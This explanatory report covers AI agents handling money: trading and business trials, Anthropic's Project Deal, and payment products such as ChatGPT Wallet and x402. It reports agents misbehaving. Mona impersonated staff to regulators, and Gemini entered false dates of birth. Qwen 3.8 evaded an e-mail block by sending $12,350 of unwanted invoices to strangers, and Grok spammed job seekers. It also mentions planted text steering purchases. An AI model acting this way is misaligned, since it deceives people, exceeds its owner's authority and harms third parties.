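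Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that people probably couldn't do much better than an agent at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs builds AI-run businesses, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Fortune test does support Petersson's narrower point that an agent does well with one task but gets overwhelmed by many at once. An owner who delegates a long task full of small orders therefore needs to check for missing purchases as well as bad ones.

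### A market with no people in it

Claudius dealt with human customers, whereas in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents represented both the buyer and the seller and acted without human approval. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed every volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions.

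The agents then traded on Slack for a week. A program picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents couldn't ask their owners questions during the trading. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which would count, and didn't tell the participants which. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

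In the market whose deals the participants honored, every agent ran on Opus. The agents made 186 deals on their own, from more than 500 listed items. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or a little over $20 each on average. Afterwards the participants met and handed over the goods.

The mixed markets let Anthropic compare the models. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model made no difference. Researchers usually treat values above 0.05 as compatible with chance.

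| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may also have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

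People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to rule out chance at the usual threshold, so the split is weak evidence that they couldn't tell the difference. Participants could also compare their results across four markets, while the owner of the garden-tool firm would see only one furniture order. If the buyer's discount of about 12% carried over to a $1,900 order, a weaker agent would cost the firm about $230 without anything looking wrong. The experiment doesn't show that the discount would carry over to purchases of that size.

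Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Buyers who gave it paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled for a week in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Anthropic acknowledges contrary research by Imas, Lee and Misra, which finds that people's instructions do affect how well their agents negotiate. The choice of model may still matter more than the wording of the instructions, at least when all the agents come from one developer.

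One participant's agent bought the same model of snowboard that its owner already had. It had correctly inferred the owner's taste from a short interview but didn't know that the owner had one. Economists worry about incomplete instructions of this kind, though here a glance at the order would have prevented the mistake. Another agent chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a present for itself, but this purchase was also authorized, because a participant had told it to buy itself something for under $5.

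The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents. They traded with colleagues and spent money the company had given them. Other people would probably trust the agents less and have more reason to cheat each other, so the finding that 46% of participants would pay for such a service is weak evidence about public demand. The sample matters less for the comparison of models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

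### Shops and start-ups run by agents

Andon Labs gave agents much larger responsibilities in 2026. It took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and provided a budget of $100,000, according to Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*. An agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, Axios reports in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent describes making dozens of decisions a day, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. Luna consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

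An agent's claims about its own independence need checking. Luna told Sherwood News that it owns and operates the shop, but Lichtenberg notes that Andon Labs employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. By August, one worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Luna eventually recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

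In April, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, took charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where people make and serve the coffee. The café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, or about $330 a day (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). By early May, less than $5,000 of the original budget remained (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). In November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days Mona's computing bill matched or exceeded the café's revenue (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026). Ten customers would each have to spend $33 to match the average daily revenue of the first two weeks, so much of the early trade probably came from curiosity.

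Mona, Andon Labs' AI agent at a café in Stockholm, made frequent but inexpensive mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a public shelf. They could see at once that the orders were wrong, but a spending cap would have allowed nearly all of them. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona posed as two employees in e-mails to the city's regulators.

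A single shop is a poor test of its manager because its results also depend on location and rent. Andon Labs therefore started 15 online businesses at the end of November 2026, five for each of three new models. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website. The agents had to invent a product, deliver within 24 hours and give easy refunds, and they couldn't contact strangers to sell to them. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

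| Model | Sales in five businesses | Average loss per business | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Spent little on advertising; turned away paying customers; asked for human help 21 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Advertised heavily; refused to enter a false date of birth |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Entered invented dates of birth; promised things it did not have |

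GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by taking almost no action. Its predecessor had led Vending-Bench 2, where customers arrived on their own, but agents in this trial had to find them. Fable 5.2 converted 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people.

The losses don't prove that people would have done better, because few firms make a profit within days of being founded and Andon Labs ran no human teams with the same budget. Each model ran only five businesses, so one bad idea can also decide the ranking. Fable 5.2's worst business, which sold funeral programmes, accounts for half of its total loss. The trial does show that models can still struggle to find customers, even when they can complete far longer software tasks than the model that first ran Claudius.

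The company Bottleneck Labs imposed fewer rules. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours and $350 to grow an existing phone app. It spent about $100 and brought in five new users but no revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, most of which was presumably the cost of running the model. The company's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial in which seven agents each had a computer and a bank account with $300, and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours.

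They earned nothing from customers. Almost every agent spent most of its time idle because it had told its software to wait, in one case for more than 40 hours. Others were too active. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of job seekers and sent them so many offers of a paid CV service that one complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sold code reviews. When e-mail services blocked its advertising, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which e-mails invoices to customers automatically, and sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. Staff halted the run after recipients complained, and cancelled every invoice.

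The seven agents spent about $360 from their accounts and used about $2,800 of computing, or about $400 each. Each agent started with $300, so if they had paid their own running costs, as an own-account agent might have to, they would on average have run out of money before the 72 hours were up.

### Trading contests

Financial trading is a much easier test to set up, since an agent needs no customers and the account balance gives a clear result. In autumn 2025, the research lab Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, in which six models used the same set of prompts to trade cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 explains that it used real money because simulated trading can't reveal every problem with carrying out an order. The contest lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds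 LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Protos puts the last model's loss at 63%. By ForkLog's figures, the six together lost $17,702 of their $60,000, or 30%. Each model had only one trial, which is too few to conclude that Qwen can trade and the others can't. If every model had an even chance of ending up ahead, at least four of the six would still lose money about a third of the time. The size of the losses is stronger evidence, but a standard t-test on the six returns gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the average loss, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also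 overstates the evidence, because it treats the six results as independent, although all six agents traded the same kind of asset during the same fortnight.

Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* credits Qwen's win to not trading too often, but one winning run can't establish that. Nof1's founder, who was more cautious, told Benzinga that the models handle series of numbers badly and had little else to go on, and promised more statistical rigour in later rounds.

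A second contest gives some idea of how stable such rankings are. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks from April 2026. The school calls the trading live but doesn't state that the money was real. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena. Qwen came first in both contests, but a model picked at random from the ten would have had a 10% chance of winning the second. Qwen's second win is also uncertain, because another passage of the school's announcement names Kimi as the best performer. The second contest also used newer versions of the models and different assets.

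The school found that neither frequent trading nor greater risk reliably brought higher returns, and that the ranking didn't match the results of its earlier reasoning tests. Investors have little reason to choose a trading agent by its contest ranking until an organiser separates skill from luck. That would require running many accounts per model over many different periods and comparing them with simple rules, such as buying and holding an asset.

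### How much authority, rescue and money

The trials gave agents very different powers, and people intervened in most of them.

| Trial | Budget | Approval of purchases or trades | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, Anthropic's office | No direct access to money | Every purchase | Stopped the onion contract and the job offer |
| *Wall Street Journal* | $1,000 | None up to $80 | Stocked the machine; returned the PlayStation |
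| Project Deal | $100 per person | None | Exchanged the goods |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | Mostly none | Employed the staff; reviewed the dismissal |
| Andon Labs' online businesses | $1,000 each | None | Handled tasks that agents passed on |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | $300 each | None | Halted runs; cancelled invoices |
| Alpha Arena | $10,000 each | None | Set the rules and chose the data |

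Outside Anthropic's office, the agents mostly spent money without asking, and some divided a whole budget among aims they had chosen themselves. But their principals were not typical owners, because they could benefit even from failures. Andon Labs learns something when Mona orders eggs that nobody can cook, and a newspaper gets a good story when a vending machine goes bankrupt. These benefits offset part of the loss from a bad purchase, so such principals are likely to stop checking sooner than a shopkeeper who lives off the takings. Their willingness to delegate is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary owners will do.

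Many of the interventions had little to do with payments. People had to deal with an unlawful contract, an unlawful wage, a dismissal and many false invoices. Requiring approval for each purchase would have caught the second snowboard and the eggs, but not these problems. An owner who wants to leave an agent unsupervised on a long task has to limit what it may sign, promise and charge, as well as what it may spend.

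The sums were also too small to test how agents handle the purchases that owners would most want to check. All the deals in Project Deal together came to about half the price of the trade-fair stand. However, a small budget doesn't necessarily limit an agent to small harms, since Qwen 3.8 had $300 and billed strangers for about forty times that amount.

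## Payment products and how much authority they give agents

Unlike the companies that ran the trials, companies that sell payment products to the public have little to gain from an agent's bad purchase. The authority their products give agents is therefore better evidence of what ordinary owners might accept than the trials are, although it doesn't show how many owners use it.

| Product or standard | What it does | Agent's authority |
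|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout (OpenAI and Stripe) | Puts a "Buy" button in ChatGPT | Advising, since the user does the buying |
| ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI) | Lets an agent pay in ordinary online shops | Paying with per-purchase approval |
| Visa's planned tools for OpenAI's agents | Restrict an agent's card payments | Paying under a mandate |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Gives agents restricted card tokens | Paying under a mandate |
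| AP2 (Google) | Lets shops and payment companies verify an owner's instructions | Per-purchase approval or a mandate |
| PayBox (MoonPay) | Gives an agent a wallet that the user fills in advance | Paying under a mandate, or dividing a whole budget |
| x402 (Coinbase) | Lets a website charge software for each request | Depends on the wallet that pays |

Newer products don't always give agents more authority. PayBox, which can let an agent pay without asking, came out nearly four months before ChatGPT Wallet, which requires approval every time.

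### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

A user adds a credit card to ChatGPT Wallet once by typing its number into a secure form outside the chat. A payment processor receives the number, and OpenAI gets only a token and a few details such as the last four digits, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's help page and terms. The user's bank may ask for a code or a confirmation in its own app.

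Park also describes OpenAI's launch video, in which a user asks a dot called Rufus for a present costing about $100. Rufus suggests a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax, and the user agrees. Rufus then takes the order to the last step before payment on the shop's website and asks the user to approve a total of $66.30. The approval screen shows the shop, items, total, card, delivery details and the terms of any recurring payment.

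The card network issues a payment token only after the user taps "Approve" and passes a face or fingerprint scan. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. The dot enters these on the shop's payment page, and the network charges the user's real card. Each approval also records what the user allowed the agent to buy. Finally, Rufus warns that the card digits on the receipt may look unfamiliar.

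Wallet withholds the agent's credential until the user gives permission. If a planted instruction misleads the dot, the dot may fill the basket with the wrong items, but it can't pay for them unless the user approves the basket. The token mainly protects against theft of the card number, for example by someone who breaks into the shop's database, and doesn't prevent the dot from choosing a bad present.

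Under OpenAI's terms, an approval covers only the details on the screen, and the dot has to ask again if anything important changes before it pays. The garden-tool firm would therefore need a separate approval for each of its six suppliers. If the organiser raised the price of the floor space from $3,600 to $3,650 overnight, the dot would have to wait until morning for a new approval, even though an owner with $200 to spare would almost certainly agree. The badge-scanning app might need less attention, because a single approval could apparently start a subscription that costs $480 over a year.

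OpenAI has initially limited Wallet to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible US credit card, and they can use it only through dots. OpenAI's description also mentions agents in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. Coding agents do the kind of long task that METR measures, so their purchases would be a more direct test than purchases of presents of whether longer tasks lead to more spending.

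According to Steele, OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely" by approving spending limits, categories of purchase or time periods in advance, though biometric checks and records would remain. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. The company therefore has little direct financial reason to make people buy more through their agents, but a fee on each purchase would change that.

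### Why OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout

OpenAI's earlier payment product gave ChatGPT less authority. In Instant Checkout, launched with the payment company Stripe in September 2025, ChatGPT could recommend a product, but the user clicked "Buy", confirmed the delivery and payment details, and paid, all within the chat. Merchants paid a small fee for each completed purchase, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's 'Instant Checkout' Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. To receive orders, a merchant had to build OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol into its own systems or connect through Stripe.

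Very few merchants adopted ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a report that only a dozen merchants on the shop platform Shopify had gone live by March 2026. Shopify, which has millions of merchants, put the number closer to 30. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes lacklustre results that led both retailers and OpenAI to try something else.

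OpenAI had trouble signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate, handling baskets with several items and adding loyalty schemes, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms*. OpenAI itself says the first version of Instant Checkout wasn't flexible enough. It now lets merchants use their own checkouts while it focuses on helping people find products.

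Instant Checkout's failure is weak evidence about whether people want agents to decide for them, because the user still made every purchase. It is better evidence that merchants can limit what agents can do. Even someone happy to buy furniture through ChatGPT would have struggled to find a display wall, a table and four stools among 30 merchants, let alone put them all in one basket.

Wallet avoids this problem because the dot fills in the same payment page as a human customer. But the shop's website has to let the dot in, and retailers that tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts now have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI recommends that they recognise Web Bot Auth, in which bots sign their requests so that websites can verify them. A shop's fraud filter may still reject the payment.

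### Restricted tokens and signed mandates

Wang's AESP protocol enforces spending limits outside the language model, so a misled agent can't exceed them. Card networks can do the same by restricting a payment token, and AP2 does it with digital signatures.

When a shop submits a restricted token, the card network looks up the real card and the limits on the token. If the garden-tool firm's token allows up to $1,900 at two named furniture companies, the network can decline a $2,300 charge, or a $50 charge from a third company, regardless of how the agent came to make the purchase.

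Visa plans similar caps and merchant restrictions for OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that the same system could eventually pay business invoices and let coding agents buy computing power. An executive told Fortune that Visa is also changing its whole token framework and the data it collects about purchases.

Mastercard's Agent Pay already gives agents payment tokens and limits what they may do with them, according to *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, a survey of agent payment systems by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues. Fortune describes a Mastercard announcement about agents that will buy services for businesses. In its example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy from web and advertising providers for a launch campaign. This is very similar to the trade-fair task. If the coffee shop sets only a total, the agent also decides how to split it between the website and advertising, which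 puts the example on the budget-dividing rung.

AP2's signatures let others verify an instruction without having to trust the agent that delivers it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. For the furniture order, a signed mandate could work like this:

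1. The owner approves a mandate on a phone. It allows one furniture rental of up to $1,900, for delivery on 11 March, and names the agent's public key. The phone signs it.
2. The agent compares suppliers and asks one of them for a final price.
3. The agent signs the resulting order with its own key and sends it with the mandate.
4. The payment provider checks both signatures and compares the order with the limits.
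5. If everything matches, the provider pays and keeps both documents.

An agent that changed $1,900 to $2,900 would invalidate the owner's signature. VentureBeat describes the resulting records as an auditable trail from the user's request to the transaction. The records contain the instruction as well as the payment, so they would help an investigator find out how often agents decide for themselves. But a signature doesn't prove that the owner read the mandate carefully.

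The merchant and payment provider also need software that can process the mandate. AP2 is one of several formats. OpenAI and Stripe have theirs, and Alipay, the Chinese payment company, has launched its own protocol, which Forrester lists in an overview of payments by agents. In September 2025, VentureBeat noted that many financial companies backed AP2 but that it wasn't yet available in consumer products.

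### What software can't check

A mandate works best for conditions that a program can compare with the order. A program can check some of the furniture order's conditions this way, but others are much harder.

| Condition | Can software check it before paying? |
|---|---|
| The order costs no more than $1,900 | Yes |
| The supplier is on the owner's list | Yes |
| The agent pays by 1 March | Yes |
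| The furniture arrives on 11 March | Only whether the supplier promises that date |
| The display wall fits a stand three metres wide | Only if the supplier gives measurements and the mandate sets a maximum |
| The stand suits the firm | No |

Strict conditions can make the agent less useful. A list of two approved suppliers prevents payment to a fake shop, but it also rules out a cheaper third supplier that the agent might have found. The owner can turn part of "suits the firm" into rules, such as requiring at least four chairs if distributors are coming. But an owner who specified the number of chairs, the wall colour and the table height would already have done most of the choosing.

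A second language model might catch some mistakes, such as buying a children's table, but it would have little more information about the firm than the first.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authorisation to spend from authorisation to judge. In practice, an owner who signs a mandate for "furniture up to $1,900" delegates both, because the agent can't spend the money without choosing the furniture. The payment system can enforce only the spending limit, so it would approve the rental of twelve bar stools for a stand where the owner planned to hold meetings.

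### Payments of a cent

Some of an agent's purchases may be too small to be worth asking a person to approve. Suppose the garden-tool firm's agent is looking for shops to invite to the stand, and a business directory charges one cent per company record. Looking up 400 shops would cost $4.

x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed, is a way for software to make such payments. Its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe the main exchange, which for the directory could work as follows:

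1. The agent requests a record.
2. The directory's server replies that payment is required and states the amount, the currency and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet checks the request against its spending rules and signs a transfer of one cent in a stablecoin.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached.
5. A service called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator.
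6. The server sends the record once it has evidence of payment.

The agent needs no account with the directory and no checkout page, and its owner isn't involved unless the wallet's rules require it. The server needs only a valid payment, so x402 would work equally well for an agent that asks its owner before every payment and for an own-account agent that has no owner to ask.

Cards are a poor fit for these payments. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues explain that a card network authorises each payment separately, which creates a lot of overhead when an agent makes many small ones. For instance, a fixed fee of 30 cents per payment would add $120 to the $4 price of the 400 records. Blockchain transfers can have fees too, so some systems let the two sides exchange signed updates privately and settle the total later. The 400 payments could then become a single $4 transfer.

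The owner's attention costs even more. Under the earlier assumptions about errors and the owner's time, checking a one-cent purchase costs 6,250 times as much as it saves. A check would cost a dollar to save one cent even if every record were worthless and the owner always noticed.

This is a strong argument against approving each record, but the owner can still approve the total. The directory could sell a block of 400 records for $4 or bill monthly, as many data and computing companies do. The owner would make one decision, as before. Prepaid blocks work less well when the agent finds new sellers. If the 400 records came from 60 directories, the owner would have to approve 60 blocks, most of them worth a few cents. A wallet with a $5 limit for all 60 is more practical.

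Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe several ways to enforce such a limit. An owner can give the agent an allowance, and the program that controls the stablecoin will reject any transfer beyond it. With an allowance of $5, the program would reject the agent's 501st one-cent payment. A programmable wallet can check each payment against more detailed rules, including limits on how fast the agent spends and how much it spends in total. A limit of 100 payments an hour would give the owner some time to notice an agent that was buying the same record repeatedly.

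These rules don't show whether a purchase makes sense. Text hidden in one directory could lead the agent to buy 300 useless records at a valid price and within its allowance. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call this misuse under valid authorisation. They also warn that a payment can go through even if the service doesn't arrive. Losing a cent hardly matters, but the firm wouldn't want to pay $600 for freight through a system that can't confirm that a lorry came.

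Many small payments can also make agents appear to have more authority than they do. If the owner approved all six trade-fair orders and the agent bought the 400 records by itself, the agent would have made nearly 99% of the payments without approval. But the owner would have approved $7,800 of the $7,804 spent.

### A wallet the user fills in advance

PayBox lets agents spend more than tiny amounts. MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payment company, makes it for people without technical skills who use Claude or ChatGPT. The user connects PayBox in the agent's settings and adds money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. The agent can then buy from any merchant that supports purchases by agents (Fortune, 2026). For example, it can pay to hold a restaurant reservation through Resy or book a flight through a service called Brij.

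Users can limit PayBox to purchases under $100 or require it to notify them before each one, but both protections are optional. Without them, a user who asks the agent to find a good restaurant for Friday and book a table leaves both the choice and the payment to it. An agent with that authority meets Mao and colleagues' definition of an autonomous financial agent. Notification may also give users less control than approval would, depending on whether the purchase waits for their answer.

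The $100 limit would block five of the garden-tool firm's six trade-fair payments and allow only the badge-scanning app. The balance is a better safeguard because, unlike a limit per purchase, it caps total spending. The owner could load $1,900 for furniture, wait for the agent to place the order, and then add money for the next supplier. But this takes about as much attention as approving each order, and the owner wouldn't see what the agent was about to buy.

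PayBox shows that a company is willing to sell this much authority to ordinary consumers. It is weaker evidence that consumers want to grant that much, since they can put only $50 in the wallet and turn on every notification.

### More than a faster checkout

An agent that needs approval for every payment may seem to be little more than a faster checkout. Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, has suggested that agents could replace one-click purchases with "zero click" ones. If the agent can identify what the owner wants, the last click seems unnecessary.

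Much of the work comes before the click. Suppose arranging the stand by hand takes the owner ten hours, nine for finding and comparing suppliers and one for filling in forms. A faster checkout would save at most an hour. An agent that does all of it and asks for six approvals, at two minutes each, would save nine hours and 48 minutes. Removing the approvals would save only another 12 minutes.

The argument for zero clicks is stronger when there is nothing to compare. If the firm reorders the same banners from the same printer every spring, the owner might need ten minutes to place the order by hand and two minutes to approve the agent's version. The agent only speeds up checkout in this case, and approval takes up a fifth of the time the agent could save. The order is also easy to describe in a mandate because the owner already knows the supplier, the design and the approximate price.

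Waiting for approval can also defeat the purpose of a task, such as when an agent is watching for air fares to drop, or when an exhibition organiser releases a cancelled corner stand overnight to whoever pays first.

An owner who approves each purchase can still catch mistakes that a mandate can't prevent, such as choosing bar stools for a meeting. To do this well, the owner needs to see more than the shop, the items and the total. An agent could also show the two best alternatives it rejected and explain why. The owner would spend longer on each approval but would have a real choice.

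Owners may be able to choose different arrangements for different purchases. Under Visa and OpenAI's plan, for example, the firm might let the agent renew the app but have it ask about the floor space. The banners, freight and hotel rooms are worth a check but not an overnight wait, so a sensible rule would be for the agent to ask first and go ahead if the owner hasn't replied by a set time.

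## Usage records and surveys of what people let agents decide

Agent logs are better evidence of how much people delegate than the settings payment products offer. The most detailed logs come from coding agents, which rarely buy anything from shops but do incur computing costs.

### How long people leave a coding agent alone

Anthropic studied agent autonomy using complete work sessions from one product, Claude Code, and single actions from thousands of customers of its API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

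The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed, along with the models' ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

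Simpler reasons also explain why agents run unattended for less time than their measured ability would allow. Most requests are small, and agents work faster than people. Agents also fail about half of the tasks at their 50% horizon, so checking on them every few minutes may be sensible. There is an overhang only if more autonomy would be beneficial, and Anthropic has an interest in believing this because it sells the agent. Its internal figures don't establish whether this is true, because better models could explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions.

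### Approving, interrupting and asking

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. This is the best large-scale evidence that people stop approving an agent's individual steps as they gain experience, though these steps are mostly edits and commands rather than purchases.

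The heaviest users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, rather than becoming so with experience. Anthropic's figures, published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They have partly replaced approval with supervision, much like Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which the principal steps in afterwards. Supervision suits software work because programmers can test changes and undo them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its API were irreversible. Paying for non-refundable floor space would be irreversible, so the owner of the garden-tool firm would gain nothing by interrupting the agent a minute later. Programmers' habits are a better guide to how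 owners might treat refundable hotel bookings.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. On the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. The difference supports the idea that bigger tasks get looser oversight, but the tasks came from different customers, and Anthropic suspects that experienced users bring more of the complex ones.

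An agent can also hand decisions back to the user. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, requested missing credentials or access in 12%, and asked for approval in 11%. An agent with a mandate for the whole trade-fair stand might likewise ask whether the owner prefers a corner position or better furniture. The authority an owner grants is therefore an upper limit on what the agent decides alone. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

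### Who decides what, and how often it concerns money

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

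If decisions about the trade fair were divided similarly, the owner would make most of those about the stand's purpose and total budget, and the agent would make most of those about suppliers. The percentages give every decision equal weight, so choosing which file to edit counts as much as choosing the programming language. Claude's 80% share of execution decisions may therefore include few that matter.

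A prompt from someone with expertise in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. An owner who has exhibited at the same fair for ten years might similarly be able to write an instruction that keeps the agent working longer without asking a question. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person takes turns with the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and agents probably make the most decisions by themselves there.

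Few of the recorded actions concern money. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million API actions in the February sample, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. One group of actions, trading cryptocurrency for profit without human direction, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, whereas restaurant reservations were among the tasks that scored 3 to 4. But Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

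### Computing as an agent's first budget

Many agents already spend their principal's money on computing. A coding agent uses more paid tokens when it runs another test or starts three more agents, and a user who approves a file change may not have considered that cost. This is a narrow kind of financial decision because the seller and the price are normally fixed, so the agent mainly chooses how much to buy.

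In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day through coding agents, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, the garden-tool firm's $8,000 would pay for just over three days of one researcher's use. The fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

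OpenAI calculated these figures from the list prices it charges customers. They are estimates, not amounts billed, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. The researchers don't pay for the computing themselves, and their employer is trying to automate research, so the figures show how much people use agents when hardly anything discourages them.

The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. OpenAI's counts of simultaneous agents include both agents that researchers started and agents that other agents started. Some of the spending therefore comes from agents' own decisions to expand the work, but the counts don't show how much.

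People may still be supervising agents when spending is heavy. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning.

METR (2026) tested how well agents use a research budget. It asked them to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and gave them continuous access to four groups of AI chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents probably ran many of them inefficiently. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 mistook random variation in training times for progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

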